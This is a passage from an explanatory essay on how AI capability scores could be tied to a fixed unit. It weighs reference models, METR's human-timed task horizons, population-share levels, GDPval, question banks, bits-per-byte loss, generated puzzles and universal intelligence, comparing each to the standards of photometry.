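Storing the anchor's answers is better still when the list of requests is fixed, as in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, because the anchor's run-to-run variation no longer matters. Stored answers are less useful when the list grows, or when the task is to work with tools for several hours, because someone then has to run an old model on new material, perhaps on processors that did not exist when it was released.

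This is a good reply to the problem of hosted models, and builders of new scales should probably adopt it. It helps less with other causes of drift, such as changes in human voters, who can't be stored. Anyone can store and copy LLaMA-7B, but its ECI score still moved by almost 5 points in each direction because the fit around it changed. To prevent that, Epoch AI would also have to freeze the benchmarks, the results and the calculation, and the frozen benchmarks would soon be too easy for new models.

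Openness also makes it easier to train towards the test. When the anchor, judge and harness are all public, a developer can run unlimited practice matches and keep whatever changes win more of them. Keeping the requests secret would make this harder, but outsiders could then no longer repeat the measurement. The anchor itself may also have been trained towards familiar tests, as Epoch AI reports some evidence that open-weight models are optimised for benchmarks more aggressively than others. If the anchor's results on those tests are inflated, it would do worse on unfamiliar ones, and every model measured against it there would look better than it should.

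A frozen reference model still becomes outdated. Gemma 3 27B, if frozen, will give the same answers in 2030 as in 2025, but models released in 2030 will probably beat it on nearly every request. An evaluation that kept it as the reference would then be unable to tell those models apart, and replacing it would change what the scores mean.

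## Can human performance serve as the fixed point?

Human performance is the obvious alternative to a reference model. No company can withdraw it, and most readers have a better idea of what a programmer does in an hour than of what GPT-5 could do. Evaluators have tied AI scores to human performance by timing people on tasks, estimating what share of humanity would succeed, and saving professionals' finished work to compare with models' output.

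### Timing people on the same tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, scores models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks that require research or software engineering skills. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do, so the horizon is not the time the model itself spends working.

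The people are contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and resources as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible.

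METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one slow person. If three people finish a task in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as 2 hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be 2.3. A fourth person who gives up after 6 hours doesn't affect the figure. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates or the time someone took while testing the task.

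### Reading a horizon off the curve

Each model attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × log₂(horizon / task time)))

The logarithm makes every doubling of task length count as one step. A computer searches for the horizon and slope that best fit the model's results. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, because the logarithm is zero when the task time equals the horizon.

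GPT-5, for instance, has a horizon of 214 minutes on METR's January 2026 version of the tasks. With a slope of 0.7, a value invented for this example, its chance of success would be 78% on a one-hour task and 31% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, would be 54 minutes.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same kind of formula, with the logarithm of the horizon as the model's ability and the logarithm of the task time as the difficulty. But Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the models' own scores, so it has to fix the scores of two models to set the scale. METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, so human minutes set both the zero point and the step size. METR also fits each model's curve separately, so adding a strong new model doesn't change any other model's horizon.

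The time people take to complete a task predicts only loosely how difficult it is for AI. When METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, it also looked at the model's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The steps on a scale of human time are also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

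### Old models, new horizons

In January 2026 METR revised the suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228, and it changed the human time for 26 of those it kept. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new horizons for models that had not changed:

| Model | Original tasks (minutes) | Revised tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
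| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The revision lowered the horizons of weaker models and raised those of stronger ones. Moving only the scale's starting point would have changed every horizon by the same percentage. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November GPT-4 on the original tasks and 59 times on the revised ones, so the gap between them grew from 4.0 doublings to 5.9, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time for leading models' horizons since 2023 also fell, from 165 days on the original tasks to 131 days on the revised ones.

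Most of the new values lie within the old uncertainty intervals, which were wide. METR had also changed the software it uses to run the models, but it attributes only a small share of the changes to that. It thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it accepts a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" in exchange for a better suite. For a unit of measurement, such a change would be a small redefinition.

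METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the software that connects them to tools. METR's trend line back to 2019 therefore combines old estimates for the earliest models with new ones for the rest.

METR revised its estimates again in March to correct a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, although the tasks and human times had not changed. METR explains that results become more sensitive to such fitting choices as models approach the top of the suite, because they fail few of the tasks.

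### Are the tasks still long enough?

The tasks in the January suite soon proved too short. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

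METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

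The tasks are long enough again, but Faisal reports that most human times in METR's new suite are estimates. This was already true of the longest tasks in January, when METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. At the top of the scale, where the newest models are, an "hour" is now mainly an expert's guess at how long a person would need.

Measuring those times would take a lot of work. Having three people attempt each of 30 week-long tasks would take 3,600 hours, nearly two years of full-time work for one person, even if nobody failed. With month-long tasks, it would take about seven years. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow from 40 hours to 2,000 hours, a working year, in about 20 months. Tasks that nobody has finished also have no measured human time.

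### Whose hour is it?

Timing a different group of people would give different horizons. If METR's contractors had been half as fast on every task, every horizon would be twice as long, though the ratio between any two models would be the same. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert needs, because the contractors start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire or a freelancer would.

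Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect, since the people who finish a hard task tend to be the fastest. The LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) analyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a two-hour horizon could become 52 minutes or 4.6 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Time horizons are therefore better evidence of how fast models improve than of how long a task they can handle. However, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the trend, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

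Human speed also depends on tools. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot study of one task, researchers randomly gave participants one of two AI models to help them make a training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. If METR timed people again with the better assistant and all task times shrank in the same proportion, a model's eight-hour horizon would drop to about 4.4 hours without the model getting any worse. A definition in human hours would have to state which tools people may use, and in which year.

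It would also have to state the kind of work. METR has found similar growth in other fields, but the horizons differ widely. Faisal cites the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate the length of real workplace tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. His estimates are about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times as high, respectively. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers a program can check, which is rarely true of office work.

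### Levels based on the world's population

A scale can avoid the choice of experts by referring to everyone. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, define a task's level by the share of the world's population that would succeed at it:

level = −log_B(share who succeed)

The base, B, is the factor by which the share of people who can do a task shrinks from one level to the next. With a base of 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3. If 4% of people would succeed, the level is −log₁₀(0.04), or 1.40.

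Their paper also uses a second version, which divides the share by the square root of B. With a base of 10, this adds half a level, so the same task comes out at 1.90. Both versions have steps of the same size, but their zeros differ. In the second version, a task that everyone can do is at level 0.5 and no task can be at level 0, so the first version is a better definition.

The scales come from ADeLe, a method by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing increasing demands for one kind of ability or knowledge, from level 0 to level 5 and above, with three example tasks per level. A language model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 test questions. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0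 for quantitative reasoning.

An AI model's ability on each scale is then roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Its abilities don't depend on which other AI models took the test, so ADeLe needs no reference model. But a rubric can't establish that level 4 in logic is as rare an achievement as level 4 in understanding other minds. Romero and colleagues wanted to use the world's population to put all the scales in the same unit.

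### Estimating how everyone would do

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity on these questions. Romero and colleagues started from published results on text-only questions, mainly from five sources:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, from 2009
- TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for pupils in grades 4 and 8, from 2003 and 2011
- ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests
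- a 13-question reasoning test from UK Biobank, a large British health study
- ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions for comparing people with language models

They then used language models to convert the results. Each prompt contained the question, the correct answer, the share of the tested group that got it right and a description of that group. The model had to estimate the share of the world's population that would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, language, health and how much people forget after leaving school.

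To test the method, language models were given the results of one subgroup, such as women or younger people, and asked to estimate the result of the whole sample, which was already known. On ICAR, the five language models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Assuming that the whole sample would do as well as the subgroup gave an average error of about 7 points.

The estimates were much worse on TIMSS, with average errors of 12 to 16 points. They correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroups' own unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83. The language models apparently made the ranking of questions by difficulty less accurate on this test. Romero and colleagues found that errors grew with cultural distance, and they warn that language models have Western biases. They think better models and data could close the gap.

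Both checks also tested a much smaller extrapolation than the real one, because a subgroup is part of its own sample and took the same test in the same study. Extrapolating from 15-year-olds in 2009 to everyone alive today is far harder, and there were no true results to compare those estimates with.

An error of 4 percentage points in the estimated share of people who succeed has little effect on the level of an easy task but a large effect on the level of a hard one. If the true share is 50% and the estimate is 46%, the level changes from 0.30 to 0.34. If the true share is 5% and the estimate is 1%, it changes from 1.3 to 2.0. Measuring the share directly would also be difficult, since only about ten people in a random sample of a million would succeed at a level-5 task.

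Romero and colleagues used the estimates to check whether each step on the ADeLe rubrics makes a task ten times rarer, and found that it often doesn't. The table shows the share of people who would succeed at level 3, calculated from some of their estimated bases with the first formula.

| Scale | Estimated base | Share who succeed at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how much a task contains) | 32 | 1 in 33,000 |
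| Attention | 17 | 1 in 4,900 |
| Original assumption | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 1 in 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 130 |

For comprehension, the base was close to 1, so higher levels on the rubric were hardly any rarer. For understanding other minds, the higher levels even came out as easier, probably because there were too few hard examples. These figures contain the errors in the language models' estimates, so the unusual bases may reflect the estimates as much as they reflect people. They are good evidence against a universal base of 10, but it is too early to fix any of them as a constant.

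The population scale can also change over time, because Romero and colleagues base it on today's population, which changes as people age and schooling spreads. If the share of people who can do a task rises from 1% to 2%, the task's level falls from 2.0 to 1.7, and the ability of any model measured against it falls too. Replacing the language models that make the estimates could also shift the levels, so the scale still depends on AI models even though none of them has an assigned score.

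The scale also has an upper limit. About eight billion people are alive, so a task that only one of them can do is at about level 9.9 with a base of 10. A task that no one can do has no level, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. An evaluator could add higher levels to the rubric, but they would no longer describe any share of people.

### Competing against stored human work

For OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work and produced the deliverables, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a drawing. Other professionals in the same field then compare a model's deliverable with the human one without knowing which is which. The fixed reference is the stored human work, rather than times or population shares, just as AlpacaEval uses a model's stored answers.

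OpenAI usually reports the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. A model that wins 40%, ties 30% and loses 30% scores 70%. If a tie counts as half, as it usually does in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the same model scores 55%. Two equally good competitors would each score 50% under that rule, but when ties count in full, parity has no fixed score because it depends on how often they tie.

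GDPval stores the professionals' work as files that don't change, so its human reference is as stable as a reference can be. However, the files represent particular professionals on particular days, and the people who compare the deliverables can change. A judge in 2030 may expect things of a good report that nobody expected in 2025. By then professionals will probably be producing better work with AI tools, so a model that beats the stored files may not beat the professionals of the time.

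The limited range of the human comparison is a more immediate problem. When GDPval came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied against human work about 48% of the time. Within three months OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis rated GPT-5.5 531 points above the human work in its own version of the test. By the chess rule, GPT-5.5 should beat that work 96% of the time, so the comparison was already of little use for ranking the leading models. Artificial Analysis now fixes the scale to a model instead. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

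### Freezing people as a table

Photometry also depends on human performance, but its unit is stable because the agreed table of the eye's sensitivity, V(λ), has kept its values since 1924, including known errors. An evaluator could likewise publish a set of tasks with a human time for each, declare the times exact, and never update them. Under this rule, METR would not have changed 26 human times in January. A task's length in "minutes" would be its entry in the table, even if people with better tools later finished the task faster.

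Such a table would gradually stop describing people. Intelligence tests have this problem because they compare each person with a sample tested when the publisher set the norms. In 1984 the researcher James Flynn showed that Americans' average performance had risen by about 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, so someone of average ability in 1978 would have scored about 114 against the 1932 norms. Keeping the old norms would make the rise visible, but scores would no longer compare people with their contemporaries. Publishers therefore periodically test a new sample and reset the average to 100, which hides the rise.

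Old norms are better for tracking how far AI models have progressed, but deciding whether a model can replace a professional this year requires current norms. An evaluator can publish scores based on both, as long as they state which table of norms each score uses, much as a figure in lumens needs to state whether it uses the table for day vision or night vision.

Working practices change much faster than eyes do, so a table of task times would become outdated sooner than V(λ). It would also never be complete. V(λ) ends at 830 nanometres because people can see almost nothing beyond that, so nobody has needed to extend it for brighter lamps. Models, however, have now more than once passed the longest tasks that people had been timed on. METR can freeze its existing entries, but it must keep adding longer tasks, with times measured on a new group of people or guessed, and the newest models'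 scores will always depend most on those additions.

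## Can a score be defined by fixed tasks or a mathematical quantity?

The simplest way to define a score without referring to a person or an AI model is to use a list of tasks and a program that marks the answers. If an evaluator keeps the same 500 questions, marking program and setup for running models, a given percentage score means the same number of correct answers in any year.

The rule that a perfect paper scores 100% plays the same role as the 683 in the candela's definition, and it makes each of the 500 questions worth 0.2 points. The list of questions plays the same role as V(λ), because it determines how much each kind of task counts. If 300 of the questions are about coding, coding makes up 60% of the score, whether or not anyone intended that. Two laboratories with the same files can test the same model independently, and their results should agree apart from random variation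 between runs.

The definition also includes the marking program's faults. If the program accepts "0.5" but rejects "1/2", a model that writes fractions loses marks wherever and whenever it is tested.

### Wrong keys, leaked answers and ceilings

Suppose the answer key is wrong for 10 of the 500 questions. A model that answers everything correctly scores 98%, while a model that memorised the key scores 100%. A model that guesses at random still scores about 25% on questions with four options. Ho and colleagues mention both effects as reasons real scores may not run from 0% to 100%.

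Leaked questions do more damage. If a fifth of the questions end up in a model's training data and it remembers all of those answers, a model that would otherwise score 60% scores 68%. Checking the files wouldn't reveal the leak, because the questions and the program haven't changed. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the risk of leaks is why the GPT-4.5 team preferred to track how well the model predicted the company's unpublished internal code.

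A frozen test also has a maximum score. A lamp twice as bright gives twice as many lumens, but no model can score above 100%, so the test stops distinguishing between models as they approach that limit. Ho and colleagues write that most benchmarks reach this point within years or even months.

### A bank of questions with fixed difficulties

Educational testers avoid part of this problem with a question bank. They test the questions on a group of people, estimate each question's difficulty and slope once, and hold those values constant. Later test-takers can answer different questions from the bank and still get comparable scores. An AI score built this way would differ from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which re-estimates everything together whenever new data arrive.

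Two benchmarks with values published by Epoch AI can serve as a bank of two items. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Turning the index's formula round gives the ability that a score on one item implies:

ability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

Suppose a new model, X, scores 65% on WeirdML and 80% on ARC-AGI. The first score implies an ability of 153.1 and the second implies 152.0. If the two benchmarks have the same number of questions, the ability that makes both scores most probable is 152.2, which can be calculated without refitting any other model. This estimate is closer to the ARC-AGI figure because ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, which makes it more informative.

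The weak point is that ARC-AGI's difficulty of 145.4 was estimated from the models in the original trial. Suppose those models had practised visual puzzles, so that the estimate came out lower, at 140.4. A second model, Y, has taken only WeirdML and scored 62%.

| | ARC-AGI difficulty fixed at 145.4 | ARC-AGI difficulty fixed at 140.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 152.2 | 148.2 |
| Model Y | 151.5 | 151.5 |

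X scores higher than Y with one bank and lower with the other, although neither model's answers changed. Neither bank names a reference model, but the scores still depend on the trial models. Carbon-filament lamps influenced V(λ) in a similar way.

This effect appears in real data. Ho and colleagues found that their single scale predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. A bank tested mostly on Claude models would therefore list coding as easier, relative to images, than one tested mostly on Gemini models. Ho and colleagues also think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models had yet done well on them. Fixing such an estimate early would give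 too high a score to every later model that passed the benchmark.

One item's difficulty and slope are enough to set the zero and the step of the scale, so they correspond to 683. The other items' values form the table that corresponds to V(λ), with the slopes acting as weights. Two laboratories could score a model independently with the same bank, but they could not independently reproduce the bank unless they tested it on the same models, so the laboratories would have to agree to treat its values as exact. A bank also helps to expose leaks. If models suddenly do much better on one item than their other results predict, its answers have probably leaked.

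### Bits per byte

Evaluators can also score a language model without questions, by measuring how well it predicts text. In the first stage of training, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. The result is a base model, which later stages turn into an assistant. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to score the model's predictions. The evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The evaluator repeats this for every token, takes the negative logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. The average is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower value means better predictions.

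With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits, and one to which it gave 1/2 costs 1 bit. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, describes this cost as the fewest bits that can store the token for someone who has the same model. The total is therefore the size of the smallest file into which the model could compress the text, and standard coding methods come within a couple of bits of it for long texts. Dividing by the length of the original file gives

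bits per byte = −(1 / number of bytes) × Σ log₂(probability of each token, given the text before it)

Dividing by bytes matters because developers use different tokenisers, the software that cuts text into tokens. "I like maths" is 12 bytes long. Suppose one model splits it into three tokens at 6 bits each and another splits it into six shorter tokens at 3 bits each. The first model's average per token is twice as high, but the total for each model is 18 bits, or 1.5 bits per byte. Cutting a word in two doesn't change the total, since the probabilities of the pieces multiply. A probability of 1/64 for "maths" amounts to 6 bits, as do probabilities of 1/8 for "ma" and then 1/8 for "ths".

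The independence is very nearly complete. A tokeniser can often split the same text in several ways, and evaluators normally count only one, which slightly overstates the number of bits. They also have to agree on how much earlier text the model sees, because predictions improve with more context.

Unlike an AI rating, this scale has a natural zero, which represents perfect prediction. A model that guessed evenly among the 256 possible bytes would score 8 bits per byte. Ratios are also meaningful, since halving the score halves the size of the compressed file. However, no model can score zero on real text, and nobody knows the lowest possible score for a given text.

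### The loss figures of November 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed loss as a measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. Pachocki argued that modern AI methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, and published OpenAI's own figures as a first step.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses those figures for METR. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unpublished sample of OpenAI's code. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After the trend changed in February 2026, it fell at a rate of 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI uses natural logarithms, so the earlier pace cut perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) by about 2% a year and the later pace by about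 14%.

The steeper line covers less than a year, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a further concern that the figures may not allow for the new tokeniser OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the average token grew from 4 bytes to 4.2, and a model needed the same number of bits for the same code, its loss per token would rise from 0.904 to 0.949. That would hide two years of progress at the earlier pace, although bits per byte would stay at 0.326. But a tokeniser change in 2024 could not by itself explain a break in 2026.

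The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape came from using code as the test text, since developers now train their models on more code. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts that the jump is real but explains that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and the improvements of those years arrived all at once. This explanation fits the timing and, if correct, would make 0.156 a poor guide to future years.

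### What loss leaves out

A model's usefulness can keep growing after pretraining ends, but its loss stays fixed. Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces part of that reply's comparison of loss with a capability index called AECI.

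| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but ranks third on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. A scale based on loss alone would have shown almost no progress while OpenAI's models went from answering questions to carrying out long tasks with tools.

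In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how fast models' ECI scores diverge from their base models' loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and calculated their base models' loss in a form that does not depend on the tokeniser. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI scores. At equal loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher, about half the 13.3 points that the best open-weight models were gaining each year.

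Suppose a committee fixed an exact number of capability points per bit, as the 1979 conference fixed 683 lumens per watt of green light. If Ivanov's trend continued, the conversion would be off by about 7 points after one year and 14 after two. Platinum's freezing point and the eye's response to green light had no such trend. Bits per byte needs no conversion constant if it is meant only to measure prediction, and the only comparable choice is base 2 for the logarithm.

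METR has also suggested why the ECI did not jump when OpenAI's loss did. Its hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Loss is measured one token at a time, whereas a worked solution can be thousands of tokens long.

Loss does have an advantage over marked answers because it changes smoothly. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) traces the difference to the wrong options in multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40%. If the other three options have 20% each, the model picks the right one. If one of them has 45%, the model picks that one and gets no marks. The loss on the right answer is 1.32 bits in both cases.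 Small improvements therefore show up in the loss before the marks.

### Whose text?

The choice of text affects a bits-per-byte score much as V(λ) affects a measurement of light, because a model's score depends on how much code, medical terminology or dialogue the text contains. Smith, Richardson, Dodge and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that measures prediction separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, because a result on one kind may not carry over to others. In Ivanov's data, the choice of text mattered less than Ord's objection implies. Mixtures of web text, code and miscellaneous writing gave nearly the same trend, though single datasets did not always agree as closely. Similarly, V(λ) worked well for lamps with broad spectra and less well for lamps with narrow ones.

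A more basic difficulty is that a model trained on text that resembles the test will predict it better without being more capable in general. If the test text itself is in the training data, the score means very little. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained models on the public text collections of different years and decided against comparing them by loss on one fixed dataset because their training data differed.

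OpenAI keeps its text private, so no other laboratory can measure models on its scale. Anthropic also uses its own text, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the two companies' curves can be compared in shape but not in height. Ivanov used text written after all his models had finished training, so it could not have leaked into their training data, but such text has to be replaced every year or so. New text may also be easier to predict if AI models wrote part of it.

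The Hutter Prize, a contest to compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia, avoids the problem by adding the size of the decompression program to the size of the compressed file. Memorising the text gains nothing, because the program would have to contain it. This rule works for small programs, but it would rank today's AI models mainly by size. A leading model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, so the model would score worse than a program that simply stored the original text.

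Laboratories that agreed on a text could independently measure an open-weight model's loss on it to many decimal places. For hosted models, they would depend on the developers, who rarely show outsiders the full probabilities and usually release the finished assistant rather than the base model. A developer could also manipulate the result. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z but could be as capable as any other model.

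### Problems made to order

A program can generate new problems from a recipe, with a number that sets their difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs take 31 moves and 10 take 1,023. An evaluator could define a model's score as the number of discs at which the model solves the puzzle half the time.

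Difficulty is measured in discs, a unit that needs no calibration, and the scale has no ceiling. Two laboratories can build the test from a published description, as photometrists could build a Hefner lamp. For puzzles with more variety, each laboratory can generate its own problems, so leaked answers don't help. This is the easiest of the definitions here to realise independently.

Past the first few discs, however, the score measures how rarely the model slips while writing out a long routine. Suppose a model knows the method but makes a mistake on one move in a thousand. It completes the 9-disc puzzle 60% of the time, the 10-disc puzzle 36% and the 11-disc puzzle 13%. Cutting its error rate to a tenth raises its score by a little over three discs. The definition also has to state which tools are allowed, because a model that may write and run code can solve the puzzle for any number of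 discs with a ten-line program, until it runs out of time.

The number of moves a puzzle takes is also not a consistent measure of difficulty across puzzles. In The Illusion of Thinking (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the 5-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. They also included river crossings with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three, which have no solution, and critics pointed out that models had lost marks for failing to find one. When a rule generates the puzzles, a mistake in the rule can make any number of them invalid.

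Increasing a mathematical quantity, such as the number of constraints in a puzzle, does not always make a problem harder. In 1992, Mitchell, Selman and Levesque tested a program on random logic puzzles in which each constraint involves three yes-or-no variables. Puzzles with few constraints per variable were easy because many assignments satisfy them, and puzzles with many were easy because a search soon runs into a contradiction. The program took longest at about 4.3 constraints per variable. Difficulty also depends on the solver's method.

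The choice of puzzle families and their weights would play the same role as the V(λ) table, and mathematics does not determine that choice. Publishing the recipe would also let developers produce unlimited practice material, so a model could improve by several discs without getting better at anything else.

### Every possible task at once

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to remove that choice in 2007 by including every task that a computer could in principle set. An agent, meaning anything that takes actions and receives observations and rewards, has a universal intelligence of

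Υ(agent) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(agent, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward can't exceed 1. V here is the agent's expected total reward in an environment and is unrelated to the eye table. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count more. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

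The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or formally, on the chosen reference machine. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent P scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, while agent Q scores 0.3 and 0.8. On machine 1, the shortest program for the maze is 3 bits long and the shortest for the card game is 5 bits. On machine 2, the maze takes 5 bits and the card game takes 3.

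| | Weight of maze | Weight of card game | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0.119 | 0.063 |
| Machine 2 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 0.053 | 0.109 |

A theorem limits such differences. A program for one machine runs on another once someone adds a translator, so program lengths on the two machines can differ by at most the length of the translator. That difference is small relative to a very long program, but the weights are powers of two, so a translator of 100 bits allows the weight of an environment to change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

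Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 how much the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. For any behaviour that a computer can carry out, such as repeating one action for ever, they constructed a reference machine on which an agent with that behaviour gets almost the highest score possible. The machine gives most of the weight to environments that run normally while the agent sticks to the behaviour but give no further reward once it departs from it. An agent that is optimal for one machine can also score close to the minimum on another. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to propose, is subjective.

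The machine therefore has the same role as V(λ), and the cap of 1 on total reward fixes the size of the scale, as 683 does for the lumen. No laboratory can realise the measure exactly, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Joel Veness approximated it in 2011 by running simple learning agents in randomly generated environments written in a tiny programming language. Two laboratories that agreed on the language, the time limits and the sampling method could reproduce such a score, but it would come from another test made of generated problems.

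Leike and Hutter's machines are contrived, and a committee could exclude them by choosing a short, simple machine before anyone tested an agent on it. That choice would be a convention, which is acceptable in itself because V(λ) is one too. However, Gibson and Tyndall could check their curve against the vision of about 250 people, while no experiment can show that one reference machine gives a better weighting of the world's tasks than another.

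## Is there a single quantity for an AI unit to measure?

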